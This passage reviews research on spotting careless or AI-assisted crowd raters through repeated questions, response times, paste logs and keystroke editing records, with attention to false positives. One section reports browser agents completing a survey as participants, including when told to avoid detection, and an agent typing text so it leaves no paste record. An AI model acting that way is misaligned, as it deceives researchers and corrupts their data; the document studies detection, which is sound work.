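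Raters could also manipulate this signal. If fast answers counted for more, any rater who knew this could gain influence over the model by clicking sooner.

### Asking the same question again

A developer can also measure reliability by showing a rater the same pair twice. Unlike a gold question, this output check needs no known right answer, and unlike a comparison with the majority, it does not penalise unusual tastes.

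But the repeat check penalises raters for close calls. If a rater picks the better answer with probability p each time, the two choices match with probability p² + (1 − p)². Over 20 repeats of pairs like the close one in the table, the careful rater would match about 12 times and the hasty rater about 10, which is too close to distinguish them reliably. With pairs like the clear one, they would match about 19 and 11 times. Repeats therefore work best on pairs with an obvious difference, as gold questions do.

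Some bad raters would still pass a repeated-question check. Someone who always picks the longer answer makes the same choice both times, and so does someone who always clicks on the left, unless the developer swaps the positions of the answers for the repeat.

Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should build repeated questions into their datasets to check whether raters are consistent. They suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items between repeats so that people don't remember their answers, and collecting at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. In their example, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a $5,000 job. The developer could then give less weight to inconsistent raters or leave them out.

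Their evidence comes from two datasets in which people scored answers instead of choosing between them. In PRISM, people rated chatbot replies during conversations. Ghafouri and colleagues found 44 cases in which the same person gave scores at least 15 points apart, on a 100-point scale, to the same reply from the same model to the same prompt. The average gap was 35 points. One person scored the same friendly reply to "Hello" 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. They selected these cases for their inconsistency, so we can't tell from them how common the problem is.

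In PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various requests. It contains no exact repeats, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared requests with similar meanings. For three pairs they considered equivalent, 16.7% of the comparisons showed a gap of more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to a differently worded version. But a single researcher decided which requests were equivalent. The average ratings for the two reactor requests were about 80 and 65, so raters as a group also saw a difference, and some may have had a good reason to rate them differently.

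The paper's most prominent result is that removing inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on whether a request was harmful for 18.6% of the PluriHarms requests. To measure inconsistency, Ghafouri and colleagues grouped the requests by theme, such as self-harm or privacy, and divided the variation in each person's scores within a theme by the variation in random sets of the same person's scores. They didn't use repeated questions or matched pairs for this, so a high ratio doesn't necessarily mean that a rater contradicted themselves. Someone who gives 20 to a question about avoiding the risks of self-injury and 95 to a request for methods looks inconsistent, even though the distinction is sensible, while someone who gives 90 to everything about self-injury looks consistent. Elsewhere in the paper, Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a stated safety purpose should lower a harm rating.

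Filtering by this ratio also makes the remaining ratings stricter. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the other half. In simulated panels of five, using only the more consistent half changed the majority verdict on 17 requests, and using only the less consistent half changed it on 11. Some of the changed verdicts may therefore come from having a different panel, and a comparison with randomly chosen raters would show how many. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces a better reward model.

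### Carelessness or no settled opinion

Raters who answer a repeated question inconsistently may not be reading it, or they may read carefully and have no settled view. A developer can address the first problem by replacing the rater, but this won't help with the second if most people have no settled view on the question either.

Ghafouri and colleagues think that missing opinions explain much of the inconsistency. They draw on a 1964 study of public opinion by Converse, who found that people's answers to the same political questions at different times were often only weakly related. They attribute 25 of the 44 PRISM cases to the lack of any opinion, 14 to opinions formed on the spot, and only four to confusion or inattention. In one of those four, a person gave scores of 47 and 1 to a reply that merely repeated the prompt.

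This classification can't settle the matter, because it relied heavily on the content of the exchange. Ghafouri and colleagues reasoned that nobody could have a real preference about a greeting or a thank-you, so they put all 18 such cases in the no-opinion group. But a person who scored at random without reading would have given the same scores, and the researchers acknowledge that they could not observe what the raters were thinking.

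They also report that inconsistency persisted among people who passed attention checks. In PluriHarms, inconsistency varied smoothly from person to person, with no separate cluster of bad raters. Both findings count against the idea that a few careless people cause all the inconsistency, but attention checks are easy to pass, and carelessness can also vary smoothly from person to person.

Combining repeated questions with response times could help here. Suppose two raters both pick the better answer 55% of the time. One is the hasty rater from the table, with a at 0.2 and v at 0.5. The other is careful, with a at 1, but sees hardly any difference between the answers, so v is only 0.1. Repeated questions can't distinguish them, because 2av is 0.2 for both, but their mean response times are 0.04 for the hasty rater and 1.00 for the careful one.

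Repeated choices give an estimate of av, and the ratio of mean choice to mean time gives v/a. Multiplying the two gives v², and dividing av by v/a gives a². With enough repeats, a developer could estimate how careful each rater is as well as what the rater prefers. Li and colleagues tested an estimator of v that combines choices and times in this way and found it less consistent than the simple ratio. But their program didn't need to compare one person with another, and separating v from a would be most useful for that comparison.

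The calculation also assumes that people without an opinion take a long time to choose. They may do so over a hard moral question, but are unlikely to over a reply to "Hello", where even a conscientious rater has no reason to hesitate. Ghafouri and colleagues advise developers to review unusually fast answers, but a ranking by speed gives those answers the most weight. They suggest leaving greetings and similar exchanges out of preference data, or asking only whether the reply is acceptable.

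## Pasted text and missing keystrokes in online studies

When a rater has to write an answer, a log of key presses and pastes can be better evidence of AI use than the response time. People usually get text from a chatbot by copying the question into it and pasting the reply back, so the log records pastes but few key presses. If a 400-character answer took only 30 key presses, the rater did not type it out.

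Most of the evidence on these signals comes from academics who recruit people for online studies through Mechanical Turk or Prolific, a website that caters to researchers.

### Summaries of medical abstracts

Veselovsky, Ribeiro and West (2023), in *Artificial Artificial Intelligence*, measured AI use on Mechanical Turk about six months after the release of ChatGPT. Later papers still quote their estimate that workers used a chatbot for 33% to 46% of the answers, but it is based on only 46 summaries by 44 people.

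The researchers paid workers $1 to summarise a medical journal abstract in about 100 words, which is laborious for people but easy for a chatbot. Workers had already summarised the same 16 abstracts for an experiment published in 2019, so the researchers had summaries that ChatGPT could not have written.

GPTZero, a commercial text detector, recognised only six of ten summaries that the researchers had generated with ChatGPT, so they trained a classifier for this task on the abstracts, along with 128 of the older human summaries and 320 ChatGPT summaries. It correctly classified 99% of summaries it had not seen, and 97% when the abstracts were also new to it. It rated 21 of the 46 new summaries (46%) more than 50% likely to be AI-written, and 15 of them (33%) more than 98% likely. Because there were so few summaries, the margins of error are wide, from 20% at the low end of the stricter estimate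 to 61% at the high end of the looser one.

Veselovsky and colleagues used the keystroke logs to check the classifier. Workers had typed five summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labeled all five as human-written. The researchers took this as a sign that it rarely flagged honest work. This is weak evidence, because a classifier that flagged 15 of the 46 summaries at random would have flagged none of those five about 12% of the time.

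A paste flag alone would have been useless here because it would have marked 41 of the 46 summaries, many of them by workers who had pasted sentences from the abstract and rearranged them. The source of the pasted text was more informative. In 13 of the pasted summaries, the longest passage shared with the abstract was less than a tenth of the abstract's length. The classifier labeled 10 of these as chatbot-written, compared with only five of the other pasted summaries. This check was not fully independent either, because the classifier's training data included the abstracts as examples of human writing, which made it likely to label summaries that reused their wording as human.

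The logs also showed that workers often copied the task instructions, a behavior no text detector could have found. A person about to write a summary has little reason to do that, and Veselovsky and colleagues suspected that the workers were giving the instructions to ChatGPT.

### Requests and hurdles

The follow-up, *Prevalence and Prevention of Large Language Model Use in Crowd Work* (Veselovsky, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025), moved the task to Prolific. The researchers first gave it to 161 people without mentioning AI, and the new classifier flagged 33.3% of the summaries. A classifier makes mistakes in both directions, so the share it flags is not the share that is AI-written. If it catches a share s of AI-written texts and wrongly flags a share f of human ones, then

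true share = (share flagged − f) / (s − f)

This correction raised the estimate to 35.4%. The error rates came from training data in which every text was written entirely by a person or entirely by a chatbot, so they may not hold when workers edit a chatbot's draft.

Pasting was less common on Prolific, at 53% of summaries, and was a better indicator of AI use. The classifier flagged 55% of the summaries that involved pasting and 9% of those that did not. If the classifier was right, a paste raised the probability of AI use from 33% to 55%, but a developer who treated every paste as AI use would have been wrong in nearly half of those cases.

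The researchers then divided 720 other workers among nine groups to test ways of preventing AI use. They asked some workers directly not to use a chatbot, asked others indirectly by telling them to use their own words, and made no request of the rest. Within each of these three sets, some workers saw the abstract as an image, some couldn't copy and paste on the page, and some had no restriction. Estimated AI use was 27.6% with no request and no restriction, and 15.9% with the direct request and the image. Only the indirect request had no significant effect.

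People who saw the direct request also wrote summaries that kept fewer of the abstract's key terms, and this was still true among only the summaries that the classifier labeled human. The researchers suggest that the request made people wary of reusing the abstract's wording, which would mean it made some honest work worse. The suspected AI summaries kept more of the key terms than the human ones (40.1% against 31.2%), but they were also much more similar to each other.

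Two strict rules applied to the log caught 31 people using ChatGPT by flagging impossibly fast work and pastes that contained stray text from ChatGPT's web page. When asked afterwards, only 11 of them admitted it. People who knew that researchers were studying ChatGPT use on these platforms were not significantly more or less likely to use it, but knowing about such studies is different from knowing that one's own keystrokes are being recorded.

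### Answers that nobody typed

Asher and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, started with keystrokes rather than a text classifier. They analysed three Prolific studies with 928 participants, run from May to July 2025. Their tool flagged people who had pasted text or pressed far too few keys for the length of their answer. The researchers then manually compared each flagged person's keystrokes with the final answer to decide whether that person could have typed it. About 9% of participants had submitted answers that appeared to come from AI or another outside source, even though the studies had measures to deter this.

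The manual step addresses the main weakness of a paste flag, which is that people also trigger it when they move their own sentences from one paragraph to another. In those cases, the log shows that the participant typed the sentence first. The comparison also gives the researcher evidence to show a participant who objects, which a text detector's score does not. But it establishes only that the text came from outside the page. A friend could have written it, or the participant could have written it in another program.

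Other evidence makes that innocent explanation unlikely for the group as a whole. The flagged participants were more than twice as likely as the others to share a location with another participant, possibly because they used proxies to hide their real locations. They also scored up to 1.5 standard deviations higher. If scores follow a bell curve, someone that far above the average scores higher than about 93% of people.

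High scores from AI users can hide a real effect in an experiment. Suppose a share q of participants use AI, their answers do not depend on which version of the experiment they see, and they score g standard deviations above everyone else. For a small effect, the measured effect as a fraction of the true one is then roughly

(1 − q) / √(1 + q(1 − q)g²)

The top of the fraction is the dilution caused by people who do not respond to the experiment. The bottom reflects the wider spread of scores, which makes any difference harder to see. The number of participants needed grows with the inverse square of the effect, so with q at 9% the model gives these results:

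| Score advantage of AI users (standard deviations) | Reduction in measured effect | Extra participants needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 21% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 23% |
| 1 | 13% | 31% |
| 1.5 | 16% | 43% |

In simulations by Asher and colleagues, AI use made the measured effect 10% smaller and raised the number of participants needed by up to 30%, which is in the same range. This is a fairly strong reason to keep the keystroke log, because if the researcher could identify and remove the AI users, recruiting about 10% more people would be enough to replace them.

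### The same survey on two platforms

In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025, using both multiple-choice and open-ended questions. They told the 250 participants that the page would record typing, clicks and mouse movements. All the participants lived in the United States, and requesters had approved more than 98% of their earlier work.

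Nearly a third of participants copied or pasted at least once, so Xu and Malkin needed stricter rules than flagging everyone who did. They suspected people who copied a passage from the survey and also pasted one from elsewhere, and people who pasted at least once for every open question. They also looked for traces of a chatbot's website in the pasted text, and asked participants at the end whether they had used AI. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* (2026) describes a pilot study on Prolific in which 45% of participants tried to copy or paste on a page with an open question.

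Xu and Malkin wrote their rules after reading all the responses, and report that the rules caught everyone they had come to suspect. This is not a test of the rules on new data. The results depended almost entirely on the platform:

| Platform and version of the survey | Participants | Suspected of using AI |
|---|---|---|
| Prolific, five minutes | 50 | 8% |
| Prolific, ten minutes | 50 | 2% |
| Prolific, with a request not to use AI | 50 | 0% |
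| Mechanical Turk, five minutes | 49 | 83.7% |

The differences among the Prolific groups could easily be chance, since 8% of 50 is four people, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the platforms. About 41% of the Mechanical Turk participants also had internet addresses closely related to another participant's, while none on Prolific did. So part of the problem on Mechanical Turk may be a few people running many accounts. *Is Crowdsourcing a Puppet Show?* (2025) estimated that such people ran 33% to 56.4% of the accounts in two Mechanical Turk studies.

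The source of participants matters a great deal outside Mechanical Turk too. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a study funded by Prolific, which also built the detector. Across 12 survey companies, fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses contained text that a person probably had not written. At a 13th company, the detector flagged about 16% of 400 responses.

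Xu and Malkin next compared the 46 suspected AI users with the other 153 participants:

| Measure | Suspected AI users | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Median completion time | 606.5 seconds | 372.0 seconds |
| Average mouse clicks | 71.8 | 69.1 |
| Median length of an open answer about drone data | 31 words | 12 words |
| Answered the comprehension question correctly | 67.4% | 90.9% |
| Used more than one word for the shape of a red ball | 41.3% | 5.9% |
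| Chose a scientist as an ideal dinner guest | 34.8% | 0.7% |

The percentages for each group imply that 41 of the 46 suspected AI users were on Mechanical Turk and 145 of the 153 others were on Prolific. The table is therefore very nearly a comparison of two platforms, and other differences between them, such as age, motivation or the number of people with several accounts, could explain much of it. Platform differences don't explain the choice of dinner guests as easily. Alan Turing and Leonardo da Vinci came up repeatedly, and when Xu and Malkin asked chatbots the same question, ChatGPT often suggested Leonardo.

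The completion times are a reason to be wary of using speed to find AI users. Researchers tend to expect AI users to finish faster, but the difference here ran the other way, though it was not statistically significant. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers, mostly in language technology. Of the 44 who had noticed AI-written answers in their own crowd work, 28 named unusually fast completion as a sign.

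They may have been right about their own tasks. In the Prolific study on preventing AI use, people who admitted to using ChatGPT finished their summaries 21.9% sooner than the rest. Reading and condensing an abstract takes several minutes, so a chatbot saves time. Getting a dozen-word survey answer from a chatbot may take longer than writing it. Rzeszotarski and Kittur also found that Mechanical Turk workers tend to keep several jobs open at once, and time spent on other jobs can make a five-minute survey appear to take ten.

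Leaving the page was not a reliable sign either. Xu and Malkin tested a rule that flagged anyone who switched windows at least as many times as there were open questions. Its results matched those of their paste and self-report rules for 79.9% of participants, but labeling everyone honest would have matched for 76.9%. Their other accuracy figure implies that the rule caught 24 of the 46 suspected AI users and wrongly flagged 18 of the 153 others. If it worked equally well on both platforms, it would have flagged about 20 of the 150 people on Prolific, only about three of them correctly.

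### Why blocking paste did not improve the data

Some researchers disable pasting to keep participants from submitting AI-written text. In a survey by Velutharambath and colleagues, about a third of the researchers who had noticed AI-written answers and taken precautions had done this. Xu and Malkin tried it with another 51 people on Mechanical Turk.

Xu and Malkin estimated that at least 27.5% of the group that could not paste may have used AI, compared with 83.7% when pasting was possible. The two figures come from different methods. With no pastes to count, the researchers had to judge each response from its text and the rest of the log, so part of the fall may be AI use they could no longer detect. The share of people who admitted using AI fell much less, from 38.8% to 31.4%.

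The answers did not improve. In 29.4% of responses, people answered open questions with just "yes" or "no", or wrote something unrelated. One wrote "traffic jam" when asked about rules for combining data. 13.7% of responses had no keystroke data, which had not happened in the other groups. Xu and Malkin suspect these people interfered with the logging script.

The likely reason is that blocking paste makes a chatbot less convenient without making anyone more willing to do the work. Most participants on this platform seem to have had little interest in answering a survey about drones. They had a chatbot write a fluent paragraph when they could paste, but many typed as little as the page would accept when they could not. Xu and Malkin think blocking would work better with people who mean well, though a milder measure may be enough for them. In the nine-group experiment on Prolific, hurdles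 reduced estimated AI use but had no significant effect on the quality of the summaries.

Blocking pastes makes bad answers easier to recognise, since "yes" in reply to an open question fails the simplest output check, which a fluent paragraph would pass. But the developer loses the paste record, the most useful process signal in the survey. Xu and Malkin recommend allowing pastes and recording them.

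### AI users and gold questions

The flagged participants did better than everyone else in the studies by Asher and colleagues, but worse than everyone else on the comprehension question in Xu and Malkin's survey. Both results are possible if people use a chatbot for some questions and not for others. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all answered the comprehension question correctly when Xu and Malkin tested them, so the suspected AI users who got it wrong probably hadn't used a chatbot for that question. Xu and Malkin think that some of them used one for the text boxes and clicked through the multiple-choice questions without paying attention.

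A second result from Asher and colleagues fits this explanation. The participants they flagged had higher scores, but their answers to related questionnaire items agreed less with one another (lower internal consistency). People who clicked carelessly through the questionnaires and used a chatbot for the scored tasks would produce this pattern. The difference in platforms may also have contributed, because Asher and colleagues recruited only on Prolific, while nearly all of Xu and Malkin's suspects came from Mechanical Turk.

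A developer's gold question can therefore either expose AI users or favour them. If raters click through it themselves, it works much as before. At the rates in Xu and Malkin's survey, a wrong answer would raise the probability that a rater uses AI from 8% to about 24%.

If raters who use a chatbot also give it the gold questions, the check favors them instead of screening them out. Suppose 80 of 1,000 raters give everything to a chatbot that answers 99% of gold questions correctly, while honest raters answer 90% correctly. After 20 gold questions, about 65 of the 80 AI users will have perfect scores, compared with about 112 of the 920 honest raters. A developer who keeps only the perfect scorers raises the share of AI users from 8% to 37%. Paste records are most useful when AI users and the best honest raters give the same answers.

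Open questions with no right answer worked better as output checks, at least in this survey. The question about the red ball began as an ordinary attention check, but about four in ten of the suspected AI users answered it in more than one word, for instance with a full sentence about a spherical shape. Few other participants used more than one word. Chatbots' answering habits change with every new model, so a developer would have to keep comparing raters' answers with those of current chatbots.

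Paste records may also help identify unreliable preference labels, even though a label contains no text, because developers sometimes ask raters to explain a choice in writing. The suspected AI users in Xu and Malkin's survey differed from other participants on six of the nine multiple-choice opinion questions. They were more comfortable, for instance, with a drone filming them in private places such as a bedroom. Either a chatbot chose those answers or the participants clicked without reading. In both cases, a pasted explanation would be a reason to distrust the label it accompanies. The evidence is thin, because this is again close to a comparison between platforms.

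### Limits of paste records

A paste record covers only text pasted into the monitored page. It misses AI help that reaches the answer in any other way, as well as help from a chatbot that only explained the question. The record also doesn't show what kind of help the rater received. Xu and Malkin could not tell a human answer polished by a chatbot from one the chatbot had invented, so they counted any answer written with AI assistance as AI use. Telling the two apart requires a more detailed record of how the text changed after it was pasted.

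People who draft their answers in another program are the most obvious false positives. Xu and Malkin think such people are rare because browsers now check spelling, and suggest telling participants in advance not to draft elsewhere. This is reasonable for a five-minute survey. Raters who write long answers for a living have better reasons to use a word processor, so flagging pasted text could wrongly flag many more of them.

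AI agents that operate a web browser for the user could make these records less useful. Xu and Malkin saw no sign of them among their participants in 2025, so in February 2026 they tested three commercial agents, giving each 90 attempts at the survey. Gemini never completed it, Perplexity's agent completed it 28 times, and Claude completed it 35 times. Text from Perplexity's agent registered as pastes. Claude's text registered as neither pastes nor key presses, but the log still recorded other activity, such as mouse movements, which is an unusual combination. In nearly every completed survey, the agent reported that it was AI when the form asked. Both Perplexity's agent and Claude were less likely to finish when told to avoid detection than when given a plain request. These were early products, and newer agents may behave differently.

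None of the researchers knew for certain who had used AI. Veselovsky and colleagues relied on a text classifier, Asher and colleagues on text that nobody could have typed on the page, and Xu and Malkin on pastes and admissions. Each group counted the people who met its own definition. The correction formula from the summary study shows how far such a count can be from the true share. If a method flags 9% of people, catches half of the AI users and never flags anyone else, the true share is 18%. If it instead catches 80% of the AI users but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else, the true share is about 5%.

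Xu and Malkin tried to know for certain who had used a chatbot by telling some of 88 student volunteers to use one and others not to. But the students, who took the survey in person, did not behave like people online. They didn't browse other websites during the survey, and some left a chatbot's many-paragraph answer uncut, which made it easy to spot. Guntuku and colleagues (2026) used a more direct method in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*. They looked at what workers asked a chatbot and found AI assistance in only 1% of submissions.

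## What an editing record shows about who wrote a text

A rater who reads a chatbot's answer on one screen and retypes it on another pastes nothing and presses a normal number of keys. An editing record, which holds the time and position of every character typed or deleted, can still help distinguish copying from composing. People who compose a text stop to think, go back and change their minds, while people who copy one mostly type from start to finish.

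### How composing differs from copying

Researchers who study writing divide this record into bursts and pauses. A burst is a run of typing that ends when the writer stops for about two seconds or goes back to revise. Researchers usually attribute shorter gaps to finger movement and longer ones to thinking. *IRIS* (2026), a tool that displays a document's history, classifies a long pause before a burst as planning, fast typing as drafting, and a stretch with more than three deletions as reviewing.

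The two-second limit is only a convention. Ivaska, Toropainen and Lahtinen (2025), in *Pauses during a Writing Session in two Typologically Different Languages*, use it but note that researchers have not agreed on a limit and that some use 200 milliseconds. People can plan the next sentence while typing the current one. Chukharev, Roeser and Torrance (2025), in *Lookback supports semi-parallel, just-in-time processing in second language written composition*, cite a study in which students writing on familiar topics began 71% of their sentences within a second of the previous key press. So a sentence that starts without a pause is poor evidence of copying.

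Another useful measure is the product-process ratio, the share of typed characters that remain in the final text. Someone who types 2,000 characters and keeps 1,640 has a ratio of 0.82, while someone who copies a text without typing errors has a ratio of 1.

In *Plagiarism Detection Using Keystroke Logs* (2024), Crossley, Holmes and colleagues tested these measures on 1,000 logs. They collected essays from nearly 5,000 Mechanical Turk workers before ChatGPT was released, chose 500 good ones, and paid other workers to retype them word for word. The finished texts were practically identical, so any difference between the two sets of logs had to come from the people and how they worked.

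| Average per essay | Composed | Copied |
|---|---|---|
| Length of a pause (gaps over 0.2 seconds) | 1.6 seconds | 0.75 seconds |
| Number of pauses over 2 seconds | 79 | 67 |
| Total time in pauses over 2 seconds | 1,009 seconds | 508 seconds |
| Pauses within words (gaps over 0.2 seconds) | 409 | 765 |
| Characters inserted into earlier text | 308 | 11 |
| Words deleted | 115 | 17 |
| Product-process ratio | 0.82 | 0.95 |

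The length of long pauses distinguishes composers from copyists better than the number of two-second pauses does. Composers' long pauses averaged about 13 seconds and copyists' about 8, but copyists stopped nearly as often. Copyists also paused within words almost twice as often as composers, which Crossley and colleagues attribute to the limits of working memory. Insertions differ most clearly, because composers went back and added to what they had written, while copyists had no reason to.

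A random forest using 65 such measures correctly classified 297 of 300 unseen logs (99%). The paper is inconsistent about whether one or two of the three errors were composed essays. Either way, the detector wrongly flagged about 1% of composed essays, so if only 1% of all essays were copied, about half of its flags would be wrong. Crossley and colleagues describe two composed essays that looked copied. The writers had paused for a long time, then typed with almost no insertions and few deletions. The writers may have used an early AI model or simply worked out what to say before typing.

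### From the laboratory to a real exam

The copyists in this experiment were told to copy exactly, so they had no reason to hide the copying or change the wording. Roh, Kumar and Ngo (2025), in *LLM-Assisted Cheating Detection in Korean Language via Keystrokes*, asked 69 Korean students to write some answers themselves, retype some from ChatGPT and paraphrase others. Their keystroke models recognised 94% to 100% of the retyped answers but only 71% to 87% of the paraphrased ones, and mistook most of the rest for honest work. Even the model that best recognised honest writing misclassified about 5% of it. Eighteen people who judged the answers themselves recognised only 49% of the retyped answers and 42% of the paraphrased ones, where guessing would get 33%.

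The kind of question also affected accuracy. Roh and colleagues trained models on answers to simple questions and tested them on answers to demanding ones, and vice versa. Accuracy fell below 72% for the model that used the timing of individual keys, but stayed between 81% and 87% for models that used pauses, bursts and deletions. A developer with many kinds of writing task would do better to rely on these broader patterns.

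The best evidence from real cheating comes from the Duolingo English Test, which people take at home. The exam page blocks pasting, so candidates who use outside text have to type it. In *Keystroke Analysis in Digital Test Security*, Niu, Shih and colleagues (2025) compared 12,000 answers from candidates whom proctors had caught using outside help with 126,000 from candidates with a clean record. Their best model analysed the whole sequence of key presses. When they set it to flag 1% of honest answers, it caught 41% of the copied ones. Models that used only summary figures, such as the number and average length of pauses, caught 11% to 13%.

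Those simpler models resemble the detector from the essay experiment, which caught about 99% of copying at a similar false positive rate. Exam candidates may copy only part of an answer, have only five minutes, and often write in a second language. The exam's labels are also less certain, since some candidates with a clean record may have cheated undetected. Still, the exam is closer to paid rating work than the experiment. If 1% of answers were copied, about 29% of the best model's flags would be correct.

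### Delegation and collaboration

Many developers care less about whether a rater used a chatbot than about whether the rater did any of the work. In *Does AI Assistance Leave a Temporal Fingerprint?*, Davalos and Zhang (2026) tested whether an editing record can distinguish handing a whole writing task to AI from ordinary collaboration with it.

The prose data consist of 1,447 sessions in which 63 crowd workers wrote stories and essays with suggestions from GPT-3, an early language model. In 194 sessions, the writer accepted fewer than three suggestions. The programming data include 219 traces, or records of changes to code, of which 88 involved no AI. They also include 1,331 traces from a 2019 programming course, before chatbots could have helped. Only 0.2% of these contained an insertion of more than 100 characters, so people writing their own code rarely add large blocks of text at once.

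None of the public datasets contained wholesale delegation, so Davalos and Zhang simulated it. In each of 400 simulated writing sessions, one to three pasted blocks made up 90% to 98% of the document, and the simulated writer then changed 3% to 12% of the characters. Another 150 simulated traces followed a similar pattern for code. A random forest then sorted all the sessions into three groups using features such as the largest burst, the frequency of pauses and the share of text deleted.

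Davalos and Zhang report the results as F1 scores. F1 combines precision, the share of flags that are right, with recall, the share of true cases that the detector flags:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A perfect detector has an F1 score of 1, and a detector with low precision or low recall gets a low score. F1 also depends on how common the behaviour is. A detector that catches 80% of bad work and wrongly flags 2% of good work scores 0.80 if 9% of the work is bad, but 0.42 if only 1% is.

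| Kind of work | Writing sessions | F1 for writing | Programming traces | F1 for programming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no AI help | 194 | 0.610 | 88 | 0.590 |
| Collaboration with AI | 1,253 | 0.940 | 131 | 0.701 |
| Simulated delegation | 400 | 0.998 | 150 | 0.997 |

The model had little success in telling collaboration from work with minimal help. Most of the real sessions were collaborative, so a detector that recognised delegation perfectly and called everything else collaboration would score 0.93, almost as high as the 0.940 for collaborative writing. In programming, the same rule would score 0.75, which is better than the random forest.

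Collaboration was hard to detect because each suggestion was short. AI insertions in prose averaged 68 characters, compared with 36 for the writer's own bursts, and the two ranges overlapped. The standardised difference was 3.73 with a pause limit of half a second but only 0.52 with a limit of three seconds, because a longer limit joins more of the writer's typing into each burst. GPT-3's suggestions could not exceed 30 tokens, or about 20 words, so tools that insert whole paragraphs might leave clearer traces.

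The near-perfect scores for delegation follow partly from the study's design. Davalos and Zhang defined delegation as large pastes followed by light editing, then gave the classifier features that measure large insertions and light editing. The median size of a session's largest burst was 1,477 characters in the simulated writing sessions and at most 242 in either group of real ones. Simply flagging any session with a burst of more than 511 characters caught 97% of the simulated delegation and wrongly flagged 1.7% of the real sessions. Davalos and Zhang accept that their result does not show how common delegation is or how accurate the method would be in practice.

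The false-positive rate is better supported because it comes from real people. The random forest misclassified only one of the 1,447 writing sessions and one of the 219 programming traces as delegation. But these people were doing short tasks in the monitored editor and had little reason to write anywhere else, so the data contain few of the honest habits most likely to be flagged.

The programming result came from snapshots taken 15 to 45 seconds apart, so a developer could look for large pasted blocks with an ordinary autosave, without recording every keystroke. Detecting retyped text would still require the full keystroke log.

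### What people did with the AI's text

Davalos and Zhang also measured how much of the AI's work remained in the finished product. In prose, about 93% of the characters that the AI inserted remained, compared with 90% of the characters that writers typed themselves. In code, only 14% of accepted autocomplete suggestions remained intact. Programmers discarded 62% and kept part of each of the others.

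Some of this gap comes from how they measured survival. Suppose a writer accepts ten suggestions of 100 characters each and changes seven characters in each. Then 93% of the characters survive, but no suggestion survives intact. The code measure also relied on matching strings of 20 characters, so renaming one variable could make a retained suggestion look heavily altered.

Programmers still probably reworked more of the AI's text than the writers did, since they discarded well over half of the suggestions. One possible explanation is that programmers have to fix code that doesn't run, whereas writers can leave a weak sentence alone. The writers had also chosen short suggestions, typically pausing for 2.8 seconds after accepting one, so they may have kept the text because it suited them. The two groups also had different tasks and tools, and the data can't show which explanation matters most.

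A rater could accept a chatbot's critique one sentence at a time and keep nearly all of it, and the editing record would look like normal collaboration. That is awkward for a developer who is paying for a person's own words.

### When software does the typing

An AI agent that operates the rater's browser can type an answer instead of pasting it. In *HUMANLY*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a writing platform with a detector for this kind of automated typing. They tested it on 17 submissions by people and 20 by an agent running GPT-5.5. The detector caught 17 of the agent's submissions and flagged none of the people's. Claude Opus 4.8, given the same activity logs and no training examples, caught 18 but wrongly flagged one submission by a person.

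With only 17 honest writers, an error rate of zero is weak evidence. A detector that wrongly flagged 16% of honest writers would still have about a one in twenty chance of flagging none of them. This detector also has a narrower purpose than detectors of copying, because a person who retypes a chatbot's answer really is typing by hand. Zhu and colleagues say their records cannot rule out that a writer retyped or dictated AI text. When there is too little timing data, the detector returns "inconclusive".

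Timing can also be forged, so a normal-looking record does not prove that the rater composed the text.

### Honest writers who get flagged

Several honest ways of writing produce the same editing record as delegation. Besides dictation and drafting in another program, Davalos and Zhang list resuming work done offline and pasting in a template. They conclude that a flag can be a reason to talk with the writer but can never establish misconduct.

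Second-language writers need particular attention because many raters work in a language they learned later in life. Davalos and Zhang recommend measuring false positives separately for first- and second-language writers, but the study they cite for the difference, by Roh and colleagues, looked at Koreans writing in Korean. Chukharev and colleagues provide better evidence. They had 39 American university students write one essay in English, their first language, and another in Spanish. The students hesitated more often and for longer in Spanish.

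People composing a text pause longer than people copying one, so more hesitation does not necessarily make a writer look like a copyist. But less proficient second-language writers tend to pause within words, as did the people who retyped essays for Crossley and colleagues. In a study of 26 Finnish university students, Ivaska and colleagues found that advanced learners of Swedish paused much like native writers, while even the most advanced learners of Finnish did not. A detector that works for learners of one language may therefore fail for learners of another.

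When Niu and colleagues set their detector to flag 1% of honest exam answers overall, it flagged about 0.2% of those from Northern America, 1.5% from Southern Asia and 2.8% from Eastern Asia. By these figures, an honest candidate in Eastern Asia was about 12 times as likely to be falsely flagged as one in Northern America, though the researchers consider the differences small. Undetected cheating among candidates presumed honest may explain part of the gap.

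Human review does not reliably correct such errors. Belzak, Niu and Ortmann Lee (2025), in *When Machines Mislead*, added false copying alerts to exam sessions that had already passed review, without telling the proctors. The proctors rejected only half of the false alerts. They rejected 18% of those about Chinese candidates and 68% of those about Western ones, though each group had fewer than 30 people. Under new guidelines, proctors could uphold an alert only if the video showed suspicious behaviour. They then rejected 71% of the false alerts overall, but also 13% of the genuine ones, up from 9%. A developer who has people review flags should therefore require evidence beyond the flag.

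### Critiques, corrections and clicks

Editing records work best for long critiques, because a rater who writes several paragraphs will usually leave enough pauses and revisions to compare with their earlier work. Many critiques are much shorter. Niu and colleagues excluded answers of fewer than 100 characters, and a comment such as "B invents its second source" has fewer than 30.

Corrections need a different standard of comparison because the rater starts with the model's text. In *Behavioral Differences Between Retyping, Drafting, and Editing*, Deane, Roth and colleagues (2018) compared logs of these three tasks and described editing as involving very little typing and very long pauses before jumps to another part of the text. A rater who spends four minutes checking a 1,500-character answer and changes one date has done the job well, but a detector trained on essays could easily misclassify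 the record. The product-process ratio doesn't help either, because the rater typed almost none of the final text.

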